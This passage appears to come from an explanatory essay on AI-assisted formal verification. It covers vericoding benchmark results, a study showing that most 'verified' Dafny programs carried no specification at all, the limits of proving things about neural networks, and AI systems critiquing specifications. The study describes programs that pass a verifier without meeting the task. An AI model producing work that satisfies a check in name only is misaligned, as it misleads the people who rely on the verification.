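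*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The researchers also inspected a sample of the specifications by hand and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy.

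Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what such success rates mean by rerunning an earlier system for writing verified programs, with a newer model, on simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no formal statement of what the result should be. The earlier system's instructions didn't require one, so "verified" programs were not necessarily correct. In the researchers' own system, every program had to refer to a separate specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, probably in many cases because the specification left out part of the task.

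Gross and colleagues, and the researchers who followed them, had to write a new theorem for each kind of small neural network they studied. AI systems could now do much of this work. The AI systems could also propose contracts between modules, which a solver could then check. Even proofs millions of lines long would be acceptable, since people don't have to read them.

If Gross and colleagues are right that a network's leftover errors often have no short explanation, even a better prover may need almost as much computation to prove something about those errors as it would take to run the network on every input, which is impossible for a language model.

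AI systems can also help people choose the statement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. For the program above, an AI system could compare "at least 0" with "the largest number in the list" and produce the list 5, 3, 7 with the answer 0, which satisfies only the first. That case makes it easy to see which specification is wrong, but judging between two definitions of harmful advice is much harder when the harm might appear years later.
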